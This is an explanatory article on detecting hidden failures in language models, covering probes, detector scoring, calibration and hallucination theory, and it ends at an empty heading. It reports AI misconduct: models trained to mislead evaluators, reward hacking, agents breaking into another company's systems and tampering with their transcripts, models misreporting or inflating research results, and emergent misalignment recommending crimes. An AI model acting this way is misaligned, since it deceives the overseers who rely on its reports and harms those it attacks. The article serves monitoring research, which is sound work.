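# Detecting emerging failures in AI models whose outputs and confidence scores look normal

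## Failures, outputs and internal states

A language model is a neural network that calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents run on such models. Most people who rely on one judge it by how well its text reads, how sure it sounds and how it scores on tests. All of these can look normal when something in the model's computation has gone wrong, or when training has taught the model something its developers never wanted. Researchers therefore also look for signs of failure in the reasoning text a model writes before its answer and in the numbers inside the network.

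The wider aim is monitorability, which the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute, a British government body, adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that nobody yet understands their limits well.

### From text to a next-token probability

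Before a model can process text, software cuts it into *tokens*: short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and stores a list of numbers, an embedding, for each. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens next. The embeddings pass through a stack of *layers*, and every layer makes two additions to the list at each position in the text. An attention block adds information from the lists at that position and earlier ones. A feedforward block then adds the result of a calculation on that one list alone. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same step as an equation, which in words runs:

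new list = old list + attention's addition + feedforward block's addition

The numbers in these lists are the model's *activations*, its internal state. The models examined in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) include Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta with 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. The lists at the end of each layer alone contain about 131,000 activations per token, or about 65 million for a 500-token answer.

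After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The bill comes to", and that "forty" scored 2, "fifty" 1 and "sixty" 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system draws one token from this distribution (or takes the most probable one), appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next token.

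A model's *output confidence* is the probability it assigns to its own next token or answer. A value of 0.67 for "forty" means that "forty" is a likely continuation, but the bill may still come to a different amount. Once the system picks "forty", the text no longer shows that "fifty" had a probability of 0.24, and "forty" becomes part of the input to every later step.

### What reaches an outside observer

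Models always return text, but token probabilities are only sometimes available. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) documents an option that returns the logarithm of each output token's probability, with up to five likely alternatives. Access seems to have narrowed since. A contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, writes that the option never covered the company's reasoning models. On Google's forum, the user who opened *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* got no probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though the older 2.5 Flash had returned them. These are users' accounts, not company statements, but they are a reason to check that token probabilities are available before planning to monitor a model with them. *Stated confidence*, a different measure that the model gives in words when asked, is always available.

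Many current models also write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that precedes the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with contributors from several AI companies, recommends reading this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, but acknowledges that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Customers seldom get the raw text. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for this feature of its Claude models, a second model summarises the reasoning, and the newest models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide for people who host the company's open-weight models themselves, notes that the models OpenAI hosts do not provide the raw text.

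Even a complete chain of thought may not contain everything the model computed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing out their reasoning. Its researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

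Activations exist only inside the model. Developers can record them while the model runs, as can anyone who downloads a model with public weights, but ordinary customers of a hosted model cannot.

### What makes a failure hidden

An *output-level signal* is anything an observer can measure from a model's output, such as text, token probabilities, stated confidence or test scores. A *hidden failure* is a fault in what the model computes or has learned that the output-level signals in use do not reveal.

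*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines whether a failure is detectable in terms of the measurements an operator has deployed. Each measurement has a range of values it shows when the system is healthy. A failure is detectable if at least one measurement leaves its healthy range; otherwise the operator is blind to it. Adding a measurement can therefore reveal a hidden failure without any change to the model. Bajaj separates failures that a known but missing monitor would catch from failures that no function of the available signals could catch. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The citations looked real, so reading the brief did not expose them, but searching a legal database would have.

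Bajaj's category is wider than the one here because it includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was ordinary software. Bajaj also counts 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent. That figure is hard to generalise because public records include only incidents that came to light, and nobody can count the others.

An ordinary visible error does not meet the definition because some signal in use reveals it. For example, the text is garbled, the confidence score is low, or the user can check the arithmetic. An accountant may notice a wrong answer that the accountant's client would miss, so the same error can be visible to one user and meet the definition for another.

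A correct answer can come from a faulty process, such as using the wrong evidence or inventing a source. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) examined four models that search for evidence in both text and images. Excluding correct answers that rested on a faulty process lowered the measured accuracy of Gemini 3.1, the highest scorer, from 61.3% to 54.0%. The other three models lost between 0.6 and 3 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 may have lost the most because a model with more correct answers has more that can rest on bad evidence.

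Unusual activations count as evidence of failure only once someone has linked them to a fault. *Latent Undertow* (2026) shows that a typing error makes a model's activations shift sharply at the misspelt token and settle within a handful of tokens, while the output stays fluent. The paper cites an estimate that typing and grammar errors appear in over 40% of real user inputs, so these shifts are routine, and a detector that flagged every one would be useless.

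Deliberate concealment is one possible cause of a hidden failure, but much of what researchers have documented can be explained without it. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each task and found that each model's wrong repairs were nearly identical. The obvious reading of the bug report pointed away from the real fix, and the agent made the same misreading on every run. A developer who took agreement between runs as a sign of correctness would have been misled, even though the agent was concealing nothing. In other cases, models have tried to hide what they did. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), models tried to tamper with their own transcripts in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The difference matters for monitoring because a system that conceals its conduct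 might change its behavior in response to a monitor, while a misreading does not change.

### Three time scales

Some failures form within a single answer. Suppose someone asks a model to split a restaurant bill, and it copies the price of the wine as 46 instead of 64. Every later step follows correctly from the one before, but the total and each person's share are wrong. Goel and colleagues created controlled examples of this kind of error from 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They wrote 1,400 worked solutions, of which 500 were correct and 900 had a wrong value inserted at one step and carried through all the later ones.

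Other failures build up over months of use. Suppose a shop tests its AI assistant on last winter's questions about returns. By summer the shop has new products and a new returns policy, and customers ask about things the test never covered. The model has not changed and its answers are as polished as before, but more of them are wrong. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs or outcomes a model was trained or calibrated on and those that occur in use. The model itself may also change, because a provider can update it without notice. Bajaj cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of the outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5. Long records of live systems are rare. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of one agent system, in which thousands of tests prevented none of the new kinds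 of incident and the best detector was a person reading the product. Many of the faults were in the connections between software components, not in the model.

A third group of failures arises during training. For example, a model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to copy the expected results into the code. The reward rises just as it would if the model were learning to program. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, found it in 50% to 96% of attempts across three capable open models and three benchmarks, using a broad definition that includes reasoning about hidden tests and reciting memorised solutions. Errors in the training software can also cause failures. Bajaj describes a one-line error in TRL, a widely used training library, that replaced a separate correction for each token with an average over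 the whole text. The training loss still fell normally, and a contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification.

The time scale of a failure determines which comparisons are possible. A monitor checking a single answer has data from only one run. Drift can show up in averages over thousands of answers, and a developer can compare a model with copies saved earlier in its training.

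### How a linear probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations while the model stays unchanged. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results and a constant. It then passes the sum *z* through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

In a model with only three activations, a probe for whether an answer contains an error might have weights 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2 and a constant of −1. If the activations for one answer are 2, −1 and 0.5, the sum is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 − 1 = 1.7, which the logistic function turns into a score of 0.85. If the activations for another answer are 0.5, 1 and 0, the sum is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −1.1 and the score is 0.25. By the probe's estimate, the first answer is much more likely to contain an error.

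To set the weights, researchers run the model on many inputs, record the activations, and label each case "error" or "no error". An algorithm then adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights and one constant. Researchers usually train a separate probe at every layer and keep the best. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier of this kind that uses preprocessed activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to separate true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Probes can also run before the model produces any output. Those in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) use activations from the end of the question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

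A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the model's activations. Carmichael (2026) points out in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* that this does not show that the model's own computation uses the information. For example, in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the model's last layer still recovered the right answer on 74% of the trials where the model gave the wrong one. An *internal monitor* is a detector that reads activations while a model runs or trains, as a probe can.

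### How to score a detector

Suppose a probe or other detector scores seven answers by how likely each is to be wrong, and someone then checks the answers.

| Answer | Score | On checking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.7 | right |
| C | 0.6 | wrong |
| D | 0.4 | right |
| E | 0.3 | wrong |
| F | 0.2 | right |
| G | 0.1 | right |

An operator needs a threshold to act on the scores. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags A, B and C. These include two of the three wrong answers, a *detection rate* of 67%, and one of the four right answers, a *false-alarm rate* of 25%. At 0.25, it flags all three wrong answers and two of the right ones, so the detection rate rises to 100% and the false-alarm rate to 50%.

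*AUROC* measures how well the scores rank failures above successes, without depending on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Three wrong answers and four right ones make twelve pairs. Of the wrong answers, A outscores all four right ones, C outscores three and E outscores two, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not measure *calibration*, which is how closely confidence matches how often answers are right.

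A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be a poor alarm, because failures are usually rarer than the three in seven in the toy example. If 12 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, the 0.5 threshold catches 8 of the errors and raises 247 false alarms. Goel and colleagues set their default threshold where the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by the most. In the toy example, that rule selects 0.25 over 0.5, which would catch all 12 errors in the 1,000 answers but raise 494 false alarms. The rule doesn't account for how rare failures are, so somebody has to decide separately how many false alarms are tolerable.

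An AUROC also applies only to one question about one set of cases. In the planted-error experiment, probes distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model tested, but the same probes performed close to chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. AUROCs for output-level signals can be low. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) took 3,019 high-confidence answers from the small language model that Apple ships on its devices and trained a classifier on fifteen features a user could observe, including length, readability and hedging. The classifier separated *confident errors*, wrong answers given with high confidence, from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.55.

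Two detectors with the same AUROC may catch the same failures, in which case using both is no better than using one. Carmichael tested for this overlap across 14 models, with probes that predict how badly a model will do on each token. On average, about 60% of the probes' apparent signal disappeared once the analysis accounted for output confidence, which is far easier to obtain where the provider offers it. The same two questions apply to fluent text, confidence, written reasoning, behavioural tests and activations: how much does each reveal by itself, and how much does it add for someone who already has the others? Behavioural tests can also be distorted by *evaluation awareness*, a model's dependence on cues that a test is under way.

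## What fluent and coherent text shows about correctness

A text is *fluent* if it is well formed, with the spelling, grammar and word choice of a competent writer. It has *local coherence* if each sentence follows from the one before. It is *correct* if what it states is true. Here is an invented reply from an AI assistant to a tenant who has uploaded a lease and wants to leave at the end of August:

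> Your lease requires two months' notice. To leave on 31 August, you therefore need to write to your landlord by 30 June. A letter sent in the second week of June will arrive in good time.

The reply is fluent and each sentence follows from the last. But if the lease requires three months' notice, the deadline was 31 May and the letter will arrive too late. The same three sentences would be correct for a different lease, so the tenant can't find the error from the wording and has to check the lease.

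### How an early error carries on

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. At each position, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 3.00 for a probability of 0.05, so the model improves by giving likely continuations more probability. The penalty does not depend on whether a statement is true, so training favours true statements only to the extent that they are more likely to appear in the text.

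Many leases require two months' notice and many require three, so a model that has misread the lease may assign each a substantial probability. Once the model picks "two", that word becomes part of its input. Deadlines in the training text usually agree with the notice periods stated before them, so "30 June" becomes the likely continuation. The later sentences have the same tone they would have had after "three".

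An error can spread through a whole piece of work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their work at the research group Epoch AI. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who didn't check the settings could easily have believed it.

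### Why grammar is easier to learn than birthdays

Word-by-word generation explains how an error spreads, but not why the model first makes it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the first error to the statistics of pretraining. (A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood produced by a model.) They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

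Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in almost every sentence, so training gives a model many examples of them. But a person's birthday can't be inferred from other people's birthdays, and the training text may mention it once or never. A model can therefore write sentences with perfect spelling and grammar about a subject on which it has learned almost no facts.

Kalai and colleagues make the argument precise by comparing two tasks: generating valid statements, and sorting statements into valid and false. The sorting test draws half its examples from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half at random from all the plausible false statements. They turn the language model into a sorter by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible false statements. If *V* is the number of valid ones, then:

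error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − *V*/*E* − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining.

The inequality holds because either kind of sorting mistake implies that the model generates falsehoods. If the sorter accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above the threshold and will sometimes produce it. If the sorter rejects true statements, the model has spread probability over statements below the threshold. True statements below the threshold can have a total probability of at most *V*/*E*, so nearly all the remaining probability there falls on false ones.

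Suppose the sorter is wrong about 20% of birthday statements. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is about 0.005. If δ is 0.02, at least 0.40 − 0.005 − 0.02 = 37.5% of the model's birthday statements are false. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

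These are theoretical lower bounds for models before any further training, and Kalai and colleagues cite several later training methods that reduce hallucinations. But the prediction about rarity agrees with experiments. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models invented more about concepts that appeared less often in their training data. The benchmark tests models on concepts that do not exist, and models respond to these much as they do to rare real ones. Medicine and law use many rare terms, and many users consult a model in these fields because they lack the expertise to check its answers.

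### Scoring that rewards guessing

A model that always answered "I don't know" would never give a false answer, so developers could in principle train a model to answer that way whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, Model A answers "I don't know", while Model B guesses and is right four times. Model B scores 64 and Model A scores 60, even though Model B gave 36 wrong answers and Model A gave none.

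| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Usual score | Score with −1 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 64 | 0 | 36 | 64 | 28 |

Model B wins under the usual scoring despite making 36 false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala proposes negative marks for errors. With a penalty of *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. Guessing beats the zero given for "I don't know" only if *p* exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. The abstract of a 2026 talk by Vempala calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations because they make the penalties explicit.

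The example proves that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how much of the overconfidence in real models comes from benchmark scoring. Human preferences are another likely cause. Many developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. In that training, a plausible but invented answer can get a higher reward than "I don't know."

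### What readers can tell from a polished answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers can judge an answer from its wording. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities the models assigned to the same answers reached 0.75 to 0.78. The models' computations therefore contained information about likely errors that readers could not get from the text.

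A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The shortest responses, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The long explanations had medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Readers trusted answers with long explanations more, but the extra text did not help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest responses, a difference small enough to be chance.

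Most participants were not experts in the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly repeated the model's answer and were right about as often as the model. A physicist reading an answer about physics would presumably do better. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are also old now.

Training can widen the gap between how convincing a model's answers are and how often they are right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second would rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared two small models before and after this training. One answered two-option questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.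 Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs, but the share that was correct barely rose. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before and 65% after. With a different reward model, built from general user preferences, acceptance rose from 47% to 70%. For programs, acceptance rose by 18 points. With the first reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

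The evaluators' feedback helps explain why. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. Its programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. Unlike in ordinary RLHF, the reward for programs came from passing the two easiest tests available, as a stand-in for human ratings. The three-minute limit was also very short for a passage of that length, and a careful reader with an hour would probably catch more errors.

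The two models were tiny by current standards, but far stronger ones have since produced misleading reports. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better training technique and write it up. Both struggled, and both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their working transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described in detail mechanisms that did little. Owen and Bye found nothing directly untrue in them, but had to check every result against the underlying runs to learn how little the methods had achieved.

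### Using a model as the reader

Checking every result by hand is slow, so many developers ask a language model to grade the text, but the model may favour its own work. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. A developer who asks a model to grade its own report may therefore get a favourable answer even when the report is poor, and switching to a stronger model may not help.

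### Coherent answers with harmful content

An answer can also be coherent and on topic while recommending something harmful. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice in a single field, such as car maintenance, then tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where narrow training on bad answers leads a model to behave badly in general.

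The list of crimes is readable and answers the question. A check for garbled or rambling text would pass it, though anyone who read it would see that something was wrong. Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded incoherent responses, replacing each with a new one before scoring the model's conduct. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers and saved copies of it at different points in training. The latest copy with less than 5% incoherent responses still showed significant misalignment in many fields. Because the researchers selected for coherence, their results show that coherence and bad conduct can occur together, but not how often they do.

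### Incoherence as an alarm

Later copies of o3-mini, which had become more misaligned, also gave more incoherent responses. This supports treating garbled or contradictory text as a good sign that something has gone wrong, even if fluent text proves little. A check for incoherence is easy enough to be worth running, but the important question is how much an operator can relax when it finds nothing.

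Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Ten of the wrong answers are incoherent, and so is one of the 900 right ones. Then 10 of the 11 incoherent answers are wrong (91%), as are 90 of the 989 coherent ones (9.1%). The overall error rate is 10%, so learning that an answer is coherent lowers the chance that it is wrong by less than one percentage point.

These numbers are invented, and the benefit would be larger for a model whose errors were often garbled. In the test by Pandey and colleagues, surface features barely separated confident errors from correct answers. The alarm may also work best on the crudest failures. Wang and colleagues trained some models on absurdly bad advice and others on advice that was wrong in subtle, technical ways. The models trained on absurd advice more often gave absurd answers, which were graded as incoherent, but those trained on subtly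 wrong advice were slightly more misaligned on average.

Comparing several answers to the same question can reveal errors that no single answer reveals. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different, well-formed dates for Kalai's birthday, and at most one could have been right. The method fails when a model repeats its mistake, as the coding agents in *Confident and Wrong* did.

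## What calibrated confidence promises and what it leaves out

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the probabilities that models assigned to their answers separated right from wrong much better than readers could from the wording. An operator who has such a number may want to act on it, for example by sending doubtful answers to a human checker. Where to draw the line depends on what the numbers mean, and *calibration* is the property that fixes their meaning. A confidence score is calibrated if, for every value *c*,

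P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*

The left side is the share of answers with confidence *c* that are right. Of the answers with 70% confidence, 70% are right, and the two percentages also match at 40% or 95% confidence.

Suppose a check costs £5 and always finds an error, while an error that reaches a customer costs £40. Checking saves money on average when the chance of an error exceeds 5/40, or 12.5%. If the model's confidence scores are calibrated, the operator should therefore check every answer scored below 87.5%. If the scores are too high, this rule leaves some answers unchecked even though their chance of error exceeds 12.5%.

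Calibration does not make a model better at answering questions. When a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 30% of them are still wrong. Calibration is also a property of a collection of answers, so an individual answer may have a much higher or lower chance of being right than 70%.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Here are 100 invented answers at three levels of confidence:

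| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are correct, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Here it is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.095. Real scores take many values, so analysts group answers into bins, such as all those with confidence between 0.9 and 1, and use the average confidence in each bin. A wide bin can hide miscalibration because overconfidence and underconfidence within it cancel out.

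The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At a confidence of 0.95, a right answer contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and a wrong one contributes 0.95² = 0.9025, so confident errors raise the score a lot. The average for the 100 answers is 0.206.

Discrimination, which AUROC measures, is separate from calibration. The same answers could be scored in two other ways. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.71, the overall fraction of correct answers. The second, a simple form of *recalibration*, replaces each original confidence value with the fraction of answers at that value that were correct, so 0.95 becomes 0.80 and 0.40 becomes 0.50.

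| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.095 | 0.206 | 0.64 |
| Constant 0.71 | 0 | 0.206 | 0.50 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 0.193 | 0.64 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors, because it gives every answer the same confidence. It ties with the original on the Brier score, which penalises poor discrimination as well as poor calibration. Recalibration removes the calibration error but cannot improve the AUROC, because it keeps the answers in the same order.

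### A calibrated score that hides a bad category

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 900 are right. Its ECE is zero. But 80 of the answers belong to a rare category, and only 20 of those are right. Accuracy is therefore 25% in the rare category and 95.7% (880 of 920) everywhere else. The ECE is still zero because the large overconfidence in the small group and the slight underconfidence in the large group cancel exactly.

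The rare category makes up 8% of the answers but contains 60% of the errors. If it covered a rare disease, a doctor at a clinic for that disease would get wrong answers three times out of four, all with 90% confidence.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this problem through a known way of splitting the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

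Perfect recalibration would remove the calibration loss. The *grouping loss* comes from answers that share a confidence score but differ in their real chance of being right. The irreducible loss would remain even if every answer's confidence matched its true chance of being right. In the example, the Brier score is 0.090 and the calibration loss is zero. Lowering the confidence to 0.25 in the rare category and raising it to 0.957 elsewhere would cut the Brier score to 0.053 and raise the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.79. The drop in the Brier score means the grouping loss is at least 0.037. It could be larger, because answers within either category may also differ in their chance of being right in ways that nobody has measured.

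Real models show the same pattern. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and scored its confidence by comparing repeated answers. Confidence was close to accuracy overall and satisfactory for questions about American and French people, but it was badly wrong for questions about almost all Indian and Chinese people.

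A more recent case has figures close to those in the example. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, looked at answers about computer security with 70% to 80% confidence. Average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's chain of thought had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the remaining answers. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

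### Calibration within groups

The obvious remedy is to demand calibration in each group separately:

P(correct | confidence = *c*, group = *g*) = *c*

for every confidence *c* and every group *g* on a list. Researchers call this *multicalibration*. The groups may overlap, so a question can count under "medicine", "rare diseases" and "asked in Hindi" at once. The model in the 1,000-answer example fails the test as soon as the rare category is on the list.

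Someone has to list the groups, because a score cannot be calibrated in every possible group. The smallest possible group is a single answer, which is either right or wrong, so its confidence would have to be exactly 1 or 0. A score that achieved this would already identify every error. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that guarantees for individual cases are impossible in general, and that groups are a compromise between the individual case and the overall average.

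Sometimes people can name the groups that matter. A hospital will want calibration for each speciality, and a company with customers abroad will want it for each language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that a model's final layer gave the best-calibrated confidence scores in English, but a somewhat earlier layer gave better ones in nearly all other languages. A score tuned in English may therefore be poorly calibrated in Thai.

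Other groups have no obvious name, and an algorithm has to search for them. Chen and colleagues trained a decision tree on the model's internal representation of each question to find clusters of questions with similar confidence errors. Such searches can flag groups that look bad only by chance. Among 100 groups of 20 answers with a true accuracy of 90%, about four will score 75% or less by luck. A group that looks bad therefore needs a second test on fresh answers. Even a real problem is hard to measure in a small group. At an accuracy of 25%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 80 answers, but about 15 with eight.

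Fedorova and colleagues describe an algorithm that corrects confidence scores once the groups are defined. It finds the combination of group and confidence level where the error matters most, replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy, and repeats until every group is within a set tolerance. In the 1,000-answer example, the first step would change the confidence for the rare category from 0.90 to 0.25. The researchers grouped answers by topic and by features of the chain of thought, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. Another language model labelled these features. Adding them lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks, compared with using topics alone.

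The method leaves the answering model unchanged and does not require a faithful chain of thought, only one whose features correlate with errors. It needs answers already labeled right or wrong, and it gives no guarantee for any group that was neither listed nor found by a search.

### Where a confidence score comes from

So far the score has simply been a number. In practice an operator can get one in several ways, and each misses different errors.

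| Source | How to obtain it | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability of each token in the answer | Wrong answers that earlier text has made likely |
| Token entropy | Calculate how widely the next-token probabilities are spread | Wrong answers with one dominant continuation |
| Agreement | Ask several times and compare the answers | The same wrong answer in every sample |
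| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | Errors that do not lower the number it writes |

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so many methods average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The score can also be too low when the same answer can be worded in different ways. If a model gives "30 June" a probability of 0.5 and "the end of June" 0.4, its probability for the date is 0.9, but the answer it writes scores only 0.5, which produces a false alarm rather than a missed error.

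Errors are likely to be missed when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because an answer already stated in the reasoning gets a very high probability, right or wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its parameters. A classifier combined six confidence signals to predict whether an answer was correct. For the version with 8 billion parameters, it gave the answer's log-probability a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. So, given the other five signals, a more probable answer was more likely to be wrong when the model had reasoned. In the larger version, the weight was negative in both modes. Operators cannot assume that a high token probability indicates a correct answer without testing this on the model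 and mode they use.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the sum of −*p* log *p* over the possible outcomes. For the earlier probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for "forty", "fifty" and "sixty", it is 0.83, compared with 1.10 if all three were equally likely and 0 if one were certain. High entropy may mean that the model has little information about the answer, or that many continuations would be fine. In Althoubi's tests, the AUROC of token entropy ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 for a single model, depending on the benchmark.

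Entropy works much better on whole answers than on tokens. The operator asks the same question several times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups. This measures how much the answers agree. Entropy is zero if ten answers all mean the same thing and highest if they all mean different things. Althoubi measured an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88 for this method across eight models.

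Part of the shortfall from a perfect AUROC may be unavoidable. Some right answers on a multiple-choice test are lucky guesses, and nothing in the output distinguishes them from unlucky ones. Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on a test with four options. If it picked an option at random on every question it could not answer, it got 18.1% of the questions right without guessing and another 20.5% right by luck. Lucky guesses therefore made up 53% of its right answers. An ideal signal would rank the other 47% above every wrong answer but rank the lucky guesses no better than chance, for an AUROC of 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 0.735. The observed AUROC for agreement was 0.605, which is poor, but less poor against a maximum of 0.735 than against 1.

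### Errors repeated in every sample

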